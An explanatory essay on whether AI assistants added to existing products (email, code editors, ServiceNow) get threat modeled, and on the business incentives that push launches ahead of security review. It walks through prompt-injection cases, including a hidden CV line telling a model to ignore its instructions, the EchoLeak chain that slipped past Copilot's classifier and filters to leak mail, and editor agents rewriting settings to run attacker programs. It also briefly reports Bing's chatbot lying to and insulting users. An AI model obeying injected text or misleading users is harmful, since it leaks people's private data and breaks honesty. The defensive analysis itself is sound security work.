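# Whether AI features added to existing software get threat modeled, and how company incentives decide it

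## What is threat modeling, and where does it fit in a software release?

Threat modeling means working out, from a system's design, what could go wrong through attack or misuse and what to do about it. Engineers usually do it before they write the code, and they produce a document that lists each threat with the planned response. The method comes from ordinary software, and Microsoft employees did much of the early work between about 1999 and 2012, well before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, existed. Software companies are now adding AI assistants and agents to existing products such as email, operating systems, code editors and social networks. Whether anyone threat models such an addition before it ships depends partly on the method and partly on how the company runs its releases.

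### The four questions

Most current practice follows four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, how it will respond to each problem, and whether it did a good job. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates their wording to work between 2006 and 2014. Fifteen practitioners, Shostack among them, adopted nearly the same list in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*

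Small differences in the wording of these questions can change what a team analyzes. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, a training page for security architects, lists "What are you building?" as the first question. Shostack objects to "building" because it invites a team to analyze the whole product, including finished parts, where changes cost the most and arguments drag on. He would have teams look at what they are changing now. That is sensible advice for most features, but it may be wrong for an AI feature added to an old product, since the danger can lie in how the old parts behave once a model can read and operate them. Shostack knows that some colleagues worry about threats that show up only when the parts are viewed together, but he answers that ever-larger views leave a team with fewer findings it can act on.

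A team that has found a threat can reduce it, remove it (often by dropping part of the feature), transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision to ship with a known weakness, signed by someone with the authority to make that decision. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that companies record the reasons for every approved exception and revisit the exceptions periodically.

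"Did we do a good job?" is the hardest of the four questions to answer. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a proposal for how to threat model software that contains language models, notes that the field has no agreed benchmark for a threat model's quality. Shostack suggests watching whether later tests and incidents turn up fewer or milder problems, which takes time. A company can therefore truthfully say it threat modeled a feature even if the threat model is poor.

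### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Suppose a team wants its email service to have a button that saves an attachment to the user's cloud folder. The team starts by drawing a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are the people and systems outside the team's control, here the user and the email's sender. Processes are the running programs, such as the mail server and the code behind the button. The data stores are the mailbox and the cloud folder. Data flows are drawn as arrows between the other elements.

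The team then draws trust boundaries on the sketch. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that the system trusts to different degrees. One lies between the internet and the mail server, because anyone can send an attachment. Another lies between the mail service and the storage service. Microsoft tells architects that the system has to check, at every crossing, who is asking, whether they have permission, and whether the data is acceptable.

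Many teams look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist developed by Microsoft whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. The team considers all six for each element of the diagram. The examples below come from Microsoft's training page and from *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* on MDN, a reference site for web developers.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or system | An attacker puts up a fake login page and collects passwords |
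| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | A shopper edits a hidden field in a checkout form |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it happened | A customer denies placing an order, and the logs hold no trace of it |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | A server's reply includes data fields that the requester does not need |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its users | An attacker floods a public interface until the database can take no more connections |
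| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than one should have | A user exploits a badly configured role to become an administrator |

For the attachment button, tampering might mean uploading a file whose name makes it overwrite one already in the folder. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the STRIDE checklist as an aid for newcomers and no substitute for thinking like an attacker. The team also has to list its assumptions, for instance that everyone who has logged in means well, and ask what happens if they are false. Microsoft suggests setting aside at least two hours with engineers, testers and product owners, and expects them to spend most of the first hour agreeing on how the system works.

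### From design document to release

A team should write the threat model alongside the design document, when changing the design takes little more than redrawing the sketch. The threat model can catch a missing permission check on the cloud folder, but not a mistake in code not yet written or a threat that nobody in the room thought of. Booth and colleagues recommend that a qualified person who was not involved in the design, or an automated check, then review the design against the listed risks.

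Next the engineers write the code for the button, and another engineer reviews it. Microsoft requires this review before code enters a release branch, the version it prepares for customers, and the reviewer can block the change, according to its *Security development and operations overview*. Code review is good at catching a permission check that the design called for but the programmer forgot. A reviewer reading a few hundred changed lines is less likely to notice that the design itself was wrong.

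Once the button runs, testers can attack it. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach a system's security with an adversary's tools and techniques. The testers might try to write a file into a stranger's folder. Because they work on the assembled product, they can find faulty settings and bad interactions that can't be seen in any single piece of code, but only within the time and scope the company pays for. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* likens a penetration test to a financial audit, because it checks whether the company's own controls work and should not be the main way the company finds security holes. Not every feature gets a penetration test. Booth and colleagues list it for high-risk scenarios, if resources allow. UKHSA's *Penetration testing*, the UK Health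 Security Agency's rules for its own teams, requires a test before first release, every year, and after any significant architectural change.

Red teaming is looser, in that a red team plays an adversary with a goal and takes whatever route gets there. A plain attachment button would seldom be red-teamed, but red teaming has become common for AI products, and the term now covers probing for harmful output as well as for security holes. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that AI red teams look mainly for flaws in the model and neglect how the model interacts with its users and surroundings. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly criticizes the teams because they often attack only the model, overlook easier paths to the same end, or imagine attackers without evidence about real ones. The criticism does not fit every team's stated method.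 The first lesson in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's own testers, is to understand what the system can do and where people apply it. Still, a company that says it red-teamed a feature may have tested only the model and not the email program around it. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from a volunteer software-security community, warns against assuming that an application is safe because its model is.

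The last step before release is a final approval. Microsoft requires checks and approvals in each of its five development phases, and its final security and privacy review covers new features and "material changes". A required approval like this is called a review gate, and it matters a lot which changes a company sends through it.

After release, a company can use a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Its scope is the written rule on which reports count. Booth and colleagues recommend a more basic vulnerability disclosure program, which gives researchers an easy way to report a problem whether or not they are paid. A bounty gets many more people examining the real product than any internal team can. But customers are already using the feature by then, and researchers have little reason to spend weeks on a kind of flaw that the scope excludes.

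If the button fails badly, the company should write a postmortem, which is an account of what happened, why, and what will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers, among them downtime, data loss and an engineer having to roll back a release. Most of these describe outages. A button that quietly showed files to the wrong people could meet none of them, since every server would be running normally, although Google also lets any stakeholder ask for a postmortem. Senior engineers then judge whether the draft examines the cause deeply enough. A postmortem comes too late for the people the failure hurt, but it is one of the few places where a company may discover that nobody modeled the threat. Booth and colleagues recommend changing the development process when it caused the failure.

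### Prompt injection, assistants and agents

Now suppose the email service adds a language model that reads the inbox. The model predicts the next token, roughly a fragment of a word, from all the text it is given. That text combines the developer's instructions with material to work on, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in this material to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

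Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. A language model can't enforce that separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text it is given. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. Jedrzejewski and colleagues are a little more hopeful, saying that guardrails trained into a model help mitigate the problem. These views are compatible, because a defense can stop most attacks without guaranteeing that it will stop them all. Threat modeling therefore means assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what the language model can do when they do. David C passes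 on the rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

The damage depends on whether the AI can act. If an assistant only writes text and hidden text corrupts its summary of an email, the harm comes mostly from what the reader then believes and does. An agent is an AI system that can also take actions through tools, such as sending mail or changing files. The same hidden text could make an agent forward the mailbox to a stranger before its owner has read anything. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. In STRIDE, much of this counts as elevation of privilege. Microsoft describes the most serious form as an attacker becoming part of the trusted system itself. Product names don't reliably show whether an AI can act, because companies also use the name "assistant" for software that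 does. A better test is the OWASP AI Exchange's question about building a model into a product: what can the model read, disclose, modify or trigger, and with whose privileges?

### Retrofitted AI features

A retrofitted AI feature is an AI function that a company adds to an existing product, called the host product, that was designed and reviewed without it. Examples include Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, which dates from 2004, Microsoft's Copilot in Windows, and Meta AI in WhatsApp. ChatGPT does not count, because OpenAI built it around a model from the start. Cursor is a borderline case because it is a new code editor with AI at its center, but it is built on the code of Visual Studio Code, which Microsoft first released without AI.

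Written guidance covers such additions in general terms. Microsoft says that new integrations and added features warrant an updated threat model. Booth and colleagues want a fresh review when a company puts a third-party component to a "substantially different" use, and the UK Health Security Agency calls for a new penetration test after a "significant" architectural change. The last two conditions require judgment, and a team that sees an AI panel beside the inbox as only a new panel may decide that it meets neither. A team that does update the threat model has fewer validated methods to use than it would for the attachment button. Jedrzejewski and colleagues point out that the established methods were designed for deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input, and that in 2025 methods for applications with language models still lacked empirical validation in industry.

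### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a legally required written analysis of a feature's risks to people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must write a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar requirement for safety. The largest online platforms must assess systemic risks, including risks to minors, every year and before they deploy functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

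Impact assessments look a lot like threat models. The writers describe a system, list what could go wrong, and record what the company will do about it. Both cover privacy, since the Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modeling as a search for privacy problems as well as security ones. But an impact assessment doesn't have to involve an attacker. An AI feature that copies private messages to a company's servers may require an assessment even if it works exactly as designed, while a threat model might leave out the copying and focus on who could steal the copies.

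The law determines when a company must do an impact assessment, and regulators can demand to see it. Threat modeling is usually a matter of company policy, and the resulting document normally stays inside the company. Booth and colleagues suggest only that producers consider sharing theirs with customers under controlled disclosure. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn of an impact assessment than of a threat model. An impact assessment shows that someone considered harm to users, but the company may still not have examined what a hostile email could make the feature do.

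## Why does adding AI to an old product call for a new threat model?

A hostile email can't do much to an ordinary email program, which only stores and displays the message. Once the company adds an assistant that reads the mailbox, the same message can affect what happens to the rest of the user's mail. Even if the company hasn't changed the code that receives, stores and searches mail, the assistant invalidates assumptions that reviewers relied on when they approved that code.

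### An email program before and after

Before the assistant is added, the data flow diagram is short. Anyone on the internet can send a message to the mail server, which checks it and puts it in Alice's mailbox. When Alice opens the message, the mail program displays it. When she searches, the program searches an index of her mail and returns the matches. When she presses send, her message goes out.

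Strangers' data enters only through the mail server, and reviewers know the dangers there. Attachments can carry malware, and links can lead to fake login pages. A message can also contain scripts, or images that load from the sender's server, which lets the sender see that Alice opened it. The program scans attachments, strips scripts and holds back outside images, leaving text for Alice to read. If the sender asks her to forward last month's invoices, she decides whether to do it.

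Now the company adds a panel beside the inbox, where Alice can ask when a supplier's contract runs out. The assistant searches the mailbox for messages relevant to her question and copies the best matches into a prompt, along with the question and the developer's instructions. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The model writes an answer from that text, and the panel displays it with working links and images. In a more ambitious version, the model can also call the program's functions, for instance to send a reply.

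The new diagram contains a path the old one lacked. A stranger's message travels from the internet to the mailbox, then through search into the prompt, where it sits next to Alice's private mail. The model's answer goes to the panel, and if it contains an image, the browser fetches that image from the internet. A stranger's message can therefore come in and private mail can go out, and much of the route runs through parts the company approved years ago.

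The mail filter was approved on the assumption that people would only read the text it let through. A polite English sentence is harmless on a screen, so the filter isn't designed to block it, but a model may follow it as an instruction. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, puts a trust boundary where email enters the model's context and tells developers to treat the email as hostile. A team can easily leave that boundary off its diagram. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a STRIDE analysis of a medical assistant, the analysts drew eight trust zones, including a separate one for the model's interactions, and assumed that data flows within a zone were secure. An email team that made the same assumption but drew the assistant inside the mail service's zone would never examine the flow from mailbox to model.

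Search has a subtler problem. Its permission check still confirms that Alice may read these messages, but the results now go to a model that a stranger's text can steer. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a report on an industry meeting, records one participant's complaint that people need a badge to get into the building but "the LLM gets access to everything." It advises companies that integrate a language model to revisit the trust assumptions in their APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. A strict way to do so would be to apply the rule that David C passes on, which limits a model to the privileges of whoever wrote its input. The feature is useful largely because it breaks this rule. An assistant that followed the rule could see nothing else in the mailbox after reading a stranger's invoice, so it could not tell Alice whether the invoice matched her order.

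Displaying a message also becomes riskier. The sender of an ordinary email has to choose an image's web address without knowing what else is in the mailbox, but a model can write the address after processing the private mail and include some of that mail in it. If the assistant can also send email, a call to the send function may not mean that Alice pressed the button, as its reviewers could once assume, yet the logs will still record her as the sender.

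### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, the research arm of a security startup, found nearly this design flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that Microsoft added to Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the mail, files and chats that the employee can open. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can email someone who does. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the team used one email to make Copilot leak data from an employee's session. The attack worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if she hadn't opened the email or clicked on anything.

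Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack and had three defenses against it, but each had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but it let through instructions that seemed to address a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link. A browser policy allowed images only from approved domains, but those included Microsoft's own, and on one of them a Teams service would fetch content from any web address on request. That service was a minor convenience inside Teams, but once a model could write the request, attackers could use it to send out company secrets.

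EchoLeak therefore suggests that a team can foresee a threat, defend the new component, and still miss an old service elsewhere in the company. It is poor evidence that nobody threat modeled Copilot, because Microsoft tried to block the attack at several points along the chain, according to Aim cofounder Adir Gruss (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). It is not publicly known whether anyone at Microsoft looked at the Teams service again before Copilot launched.

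Ravia calls the weakness an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text gets the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges using the powers of a more privileged one. The permission system wouldn't block Copilot's access, because Copilot only opened files that the employee could open herself.

The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives two severity scores on the standard ten-point scale, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about scope. Microsoft, unlike NIST, judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component into something under separate authority. A threat model of Copilot would have to settle the same question, which is essentially where the trust boundary lies.

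The repair was slow. Aim reported the flaw in January, Microsoft tried a fix in April, and in May it found more problems around the same weakness. Gruss told Goldman that the five months were on the "(very) high side", partly because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the vulnerability to them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the final fix to May, and Microsoft published its advisory on June 11. According to the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), customers did not need to do anything and nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft has since published another advisory, *CVE-2026-42824*, for a different Copilot flaw that let outsiders obtain information.

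### Code editors and "Secure for AI"

With code editors, the old product contributed more to the problem. Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing editors and coding assistants that use AI agents and found more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of which have CVE numbers, according to The Hacker News (2025). He named the collection IDEsaster, after IDE (integrated development environment), the term for a full-featured code editor. The affected products include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Zed, JetBrains's Junie and Claude Code.

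Every product Marzouk tested was vulnerable, as Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* also reported. This result doesn't give a rate for the industry, because The Hacker News describes the products only as popular and doesn't say how Marzouk chose them. Several also run on or inside the same base editor, Visual Studio Code, so a dangerous feature in that editor can make them all vulnerable. But Zed and the JetBrains editors have different foundations, so the problem goes beyond one company's code.

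The attacks combined a prompt injection, an agent that could act without asking, and an editor feature that worked as designed. For example, a settings file can name a program for the editor to run, perhaps one that checks code for errors. Programmers have used such settings for years, and this was reasonable while only the programmer changed the settings file. An agent that can write files in the project folder can change it too. In several products the agent could do this by default without the programmer's approval, so hostile text in a project could cause the editor to run an attacker's program. Some attacks in Marzouk's tests leaked data even with previews and approvals switched on, according to the notes to Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, a podcast interview with him.

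Marzouk concluded that the vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model", and told The Hacker News that they treat old features as safe because those features have been there for years. He inferred this from how the products behaved, since the vendors' threat models are private. Some vendors may instead have noticed the danger and accepted it, which would fit responses such as Claude Code's security warning to users. But it's unlikely that so many vendors weighed the same editor features and all decided to leave them exposed, so his explanation is probably right for most of them.

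Marzouk proposes a principle he calls "Secure for AI". Software companies already talk about products that are secure by design, meaning that engineers consider security from the start, and secure by default, meaning that the product is safe with its original settings. Marzouk would also have them consider how existing and planned AI components could use or misuse each part of the product. The principle applies to the team that owns the settings file as much as to the team building the agent, even before an agent exists. He thinks the same gap probably exists in cloud services, collaboration tools and the automated systems that build and release software, but he had not tested them.

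It is less clear how much harm the gap has done. In an article by the security company ReversingLabs on outside reactions to the research, Roger Grimes of the security firm KnowBe4 said he had not heard of any real attack involving both AI and a code editor. According to the same article, Marzouk is a Microsoft employee, so his findings covered his employer's products as well as its competitors'.

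### An identity feature at ServiceNow

An old feature can also become dangerous without prompt injection. ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to run IT support and other internal services. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, could only follow workflows a developer had laid out, such as resetting a password. Employees could also reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams, where a feature called auto-linking matched each person to a ServiceNow account.

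When ServiceNow added AI agents, it shipped new connections for them. AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, found that these connections had the same secret key in every customer's installation. Their auto-linking also accepted an email address as proof of identity, with no second check. An outsider who knew the key and an employee's email address could pass as that employee.

AppOmni judged the risk of these mistakes on their own to be "relatively minimal". With only the old chatbot behind the connection, an impostor could at most send a misleading message to a human support worker and would never see the reply. But ServiceNow also shipped an example agent that could create records almost anywhere in the system. An impostor posing as an administrator could have the agent create a new administrator account. The agent asked only the person in the conversation for confirmation,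 so the impostor could approve the request.

A team that treated AI threat modeling as only a matter of prompt injection would have missed this attack, because the agent was carrying out a request that appeared to come from a legitimate user. The old feature was only partly to blame, since the careless settings came with the AI product. The agent increased the harm an impostor could do, from sending an awkward message to taking control of the whole system.

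ServiceNow fixed the flaw on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, by replacing the key and removing the example agent. MITRE published the official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), on January 12, 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. It makes sense that EchoLeak took longer, at five months, because engineers have long known how to replace a leaked key, while Microsoft had no comparable repair for prompt injection.

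### Would an ordinary review have caught these flaws?

Some security specialists see familiar mistakes in these cases. Plushcap's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* summarizes a post by Stephen Thoemmes of the security company Snyk, which blames the ServiceNow case on broken authentication, weak identity checks and an agent with too many privileges. Reddy and Gujral matched the stages of EchoLeak to OWASP's 2021 list of common web flaws, including injection, broken access control and insecure design. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) treats all the risks on OWASP's list for language models as old web weaknesses that a model amplifies. If these are ordinary flaws, a standard review should find them, and companies need better discipline more than new threat models.

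For ServiceNow that is mostly right. A competent reviewer who knew nothing about AI would object to a secret key that is the same for every customer. But the reviewer would also have to rate the problem's severity, and an honest rating based on the old chatbot would have been low. Companies fix severe problems first and may formally accept minor ones. If someone had accepted this risk before the agent was added, the severity estimate would no longer be correct afterward, but no change in the old code would prompt anyone to review it again.

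EchoLeak is harder to call ordinary. The stages of an attack are easy to sort into categories once someone has found it. The category "injection" is also misleading, because the fix for SQL injection doesn't work on a language model. Even so, the danger was foreseeable. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that the same kind of attack had already turned up in a dozen products. His test, the "lethal trifecta", is whether a system combines private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Anyone who drew the diagram of Alice's email program could find all three in a few minutes, though finding every way to send data out takes much longer.

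The objection is weakest for the code editors, at least if ordinary review means looking for defects. ReversingLabs quotes Randolph Barr, the security chief at Cequence Security, who expects routine vulnerability scanning to miss such attacks because the editor is working as it should. A code review of the settings feature would find nothing wrong either. A design review might do better, since a data flow diagram of the whole editor would show that the agent can write a file that the editor then acts on. Engineers could have drawn that diagram with twenty-year-old methods, as long as they included the old editor as well as the agent.

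Traditional methods can find many of these threats, but the traditional scope of a review often excludes them. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defenses. They found that systems with language models inherit the threats of common software and add new ones from the model and its integration, and they want security assessments to cover all the components. Newer methods don't automatically fix the scope. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes a version of STRIDE, by Mauri and Damiani, that adds AI assets from data collection, model training and deployment. That suits a company that trains its own model, but a team connecting a finished model to a mailbox would learn more from a diagram of the mailbox.

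These cases can't show how often the problem occurs. They come from researchers who went looking for flaws, and two of the companies involved, Aim and AppOmni, sell protection against the kind of flaw they found. AI features that a company reviewed well and that never failed leave little public record.

Reviewing a whole old product again takes a lot of work. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told ReversingLabs that vendors need to reassess every feature of the base editor, which is the kind of sprawling exercise Shostack warns against. It takes less work to list what the assistant can read, write and call, then follow each item to the old features that use it. For Alice's email program, that would lead the team to the search index, the image loading and the send button, and would let it skip the spell checker. The Teams service in EchoLeak would still have been hard to find this way, because it belonged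 to a different product and was involved only through a list of trusted domains.

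## What makes a company launch before the review is done?

Tracing everything an assistant can reach through an old product may take weeks, and a company that delays the launch until the team finishes earns nothing from the feature in the meantime. Whether a company waits depends largely on who would bear the losses if something went wrong later.

### Who bears the loss

Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. In his opening example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent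 less on security.

Anderson and Moore (2006) write in *The Economics of Information Security* that a system is especially likely to fail when the person guarding it is not the person who suffers. For example, a company that adds an assistant to its email program decides how long to review it, but if an attacker uses the assistant to steal mail, much of the harm falls on the customers and the people who wrote to them.

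Customers don't pay more for carefully reviewed software, and Anderson explains why with the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars sell. Software buyers have the same problem because they can't see a company's threat model. Anderson and Moore add that the company itself often doesn't know how secure its software is.

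Buyers can see which features a product has and who released them first. Many software products also become more valuable as more people use them, and switching is expensive for customers, so an early lead can last. Anderson concluded that the "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" approach was perfectly rational in many markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

### A worked example

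In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a firm plans to add an assistant to its email program. A proper review would delay the launch by six weeks and cost the firm $3 million, or $500,000 a week. It would cut the chance of the assistant causing a serious incident from 5% to 2%. An incident would cost $150 million in total, of which the firm would bear 30% and other people the rest.

The review lowers the chance of a $150 million incident by three percentage points, which reduces expected losses across everyone affected by $4.5 million. That is more than the review's $3 million cost. But the firm would save only 30% of the $4.5 million, or $1.35 million, so it skips the review if it considers only its own finances.

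| Change to the example | Value of the review to the firm | Cost of the delay | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $1.35 million | $3 million | Skip |
| The firm bears 70% of the loss | $3.15 million | $3 million | Review |
| The review takes two weeks | $1.35 million | $1 million | Review |
| The review removes the risk entirely | $2.25 million | $3 million | Skip |

The firm would wait for the review if it bore more than two thirds of the loss, because two thirds of $4.5 million is $3 million, the cost of the delay. It would also wait if the delay cost less than $1.35 million, which at $500,000 a week means finishing in under 19 days. A more thorough review would not be enough, because even one that cut the risk from 5% to zero would save the firm only $2.25 million.

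Liability law, or executive pay tied to security, can make the firm or its managers bear more of the loss from a security failure. Starting the review early can shorten the delay, because some engineers can review the design while others write the code. A security team that keeps failing to persuade the company to wait might therefore gain more from a faster review than from a deeper one.

The example makes the decision look more precise than it would be. A finance department can estimate the $3 million from its sales forecast, but nobody has a good way to measure the 5%, especially for a new kind of feature. A manager who wants to launch can say the true figure is 1%, and the reviewers can't prove otherwise. The $3 million may also overstate what society loses from the delay, since some customers will buy a rival's assistant instead.

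### Product managers, security staff and executives

The people who decide when to launch may have even less reason to wait than the firm does. Suppose a product manager's bosses judge her by adoption figures and launch dates. She misses a target this quarter if the assistant ships six weeks late, but if it leaks mail next year, she may have changed jobs, and several teams will share the blame. The firm bears 30% of the loss in the example, while she might bear almost none of it.

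AI increases the reward for launching quickly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by the following April, according to a New York Times report that Picciano excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* (2023). Few ordinary features could bring a product manager similar growth. In TechRadar's *Beyond the hype*, the director of AI at AppOmni, the security company that found the ServiceNow flaw, complains that non-technical product managers now often lead AI projects and that the authority to release has shifted to them. The director gives no figures, and this is an interested party's opinion.

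Security staff have the opposite problem, because colleagues see the delays they cause but not the attacks they prevent. The best public descriptions of this come from people who worked on AI ethics, whose position is similar. In a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), former Google researcher Nyalleng Moorosi said that people in such jobs "were literally hired to say, I don't think this is population-ready", and so they slow the process down. Another former employee said that managers discouraged work on fairness in machine learning so persistently that it affected the person's performance review.

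An AI feature makes the reviewer's job even more awkward because prompt injection has no complete fix. A reviewer who objects to other software changes can usually name the fix, such as adding a missing permission check, and estimate how long it will take. With prompt injection, the reviewer may have to ask the team to remove the abilities that make the assistant useful, or to wait, with no estimate of how long.

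Executives face a different pressure once they have announced a date, because any delay is then public. Investors watch AI announcements closely. In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard with a demonstration that contained a factual error. Fortune (2023) reported that the company lost $100 billion in market value afterward. Google's owners bore that loss in full, which seems to contradict the economic argument, though investors may have been as worried about Google falling behind as about the chatbot being unreliable. An executive could have taken the episode as a reason to test more or as a reason to hurry. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

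### Overruled objections at Google and Microsoft

Bloomberg based its account of Google's Bard chatbot on 18 current and former Google workers and internal documents. Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, an employee asked the company not to launch in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. According to people familiar with the matter, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, overruled members of her team in March after they concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

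Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who judged a "limited experimental launch" appropriate, with extra guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

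If Gennai's account is right, Google reviewed Bard and launched it despite the reviewers' objections, which is close to risk acceptance. But Google seems to have lowered the standard before the decision. The company scores products on their readiness for release, and Gennai told staff in December 2022 that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, although child safety still needed 100%. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the flaws of anything labeled an "experiment". In terms of the worked example, the label reduces the firm's share of the loss but not the total loss.

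Bard was a separate chatbot, not a feature added to existing software, and the objections to it concerned false and dangerous answers more than attacks. But Google's older products came under the same pressure. Staff told Bloomberg that they worried about how fast the company was adding generative AI to its main products, and that it had told them not to get in the way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which interviewed six current and former Google and Meta employees, also relayed a report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the assessment of potential harms. The push for speed can also come from employees. At Meta, some wrote memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

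Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a closer example, because Microsoft added it to an existing search engine. The Times interviewed 15 current and former Microsoft and Google employees and saw internal documents. It reported that ethicists and other Microsoft employees had warned in writing, months before the launch, that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation. After the launch, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He thought that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that its lead is sometimes "measured in weeks". An executive who believes that will be very reluctant to wait six weeks for a review, whether or not the belief is true. Microsoft and Google both told the Times that they had limited the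 initial release and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content.

OpenAI, which supplied the model, had warned Microsoft against rushing it into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Business Today (2023). Soon after the release, the chatbot insulted and lied to users, and Microsoft restricted its replies.

An earlier trial of GPT-4 on Bing in India may have gone ahead without approval. According to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, a New Yorker investigation found that the trial bypassed a joint safety board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review AI systems before release. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the trial. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed it after the New Yorker published its findings. Commercial pressure is a plausible reason for skipping the board, but the account doesn't establish why Microsoft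 did it.

### Testing time at OpenAI

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Many outlets repeated the story, but they all rely on the same eight people.

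OpenAI answered that it had automated much of the testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain much of the reduction in testing time, and the number of days doesn't show how many tests the testers ran. But the sources said the testing had become less thorough and lacked resources, which automation alone wouldn't explain. They also criticized OpenAI for testing intermediate versions of models, which the company said were nearly identical to the versions it released.

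These tests concern the dangers of the model itself, such as helping someone make biological weapons, not the products that companies build it into. The report is relevant because it describes the same trade-off between review and launching sooner. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

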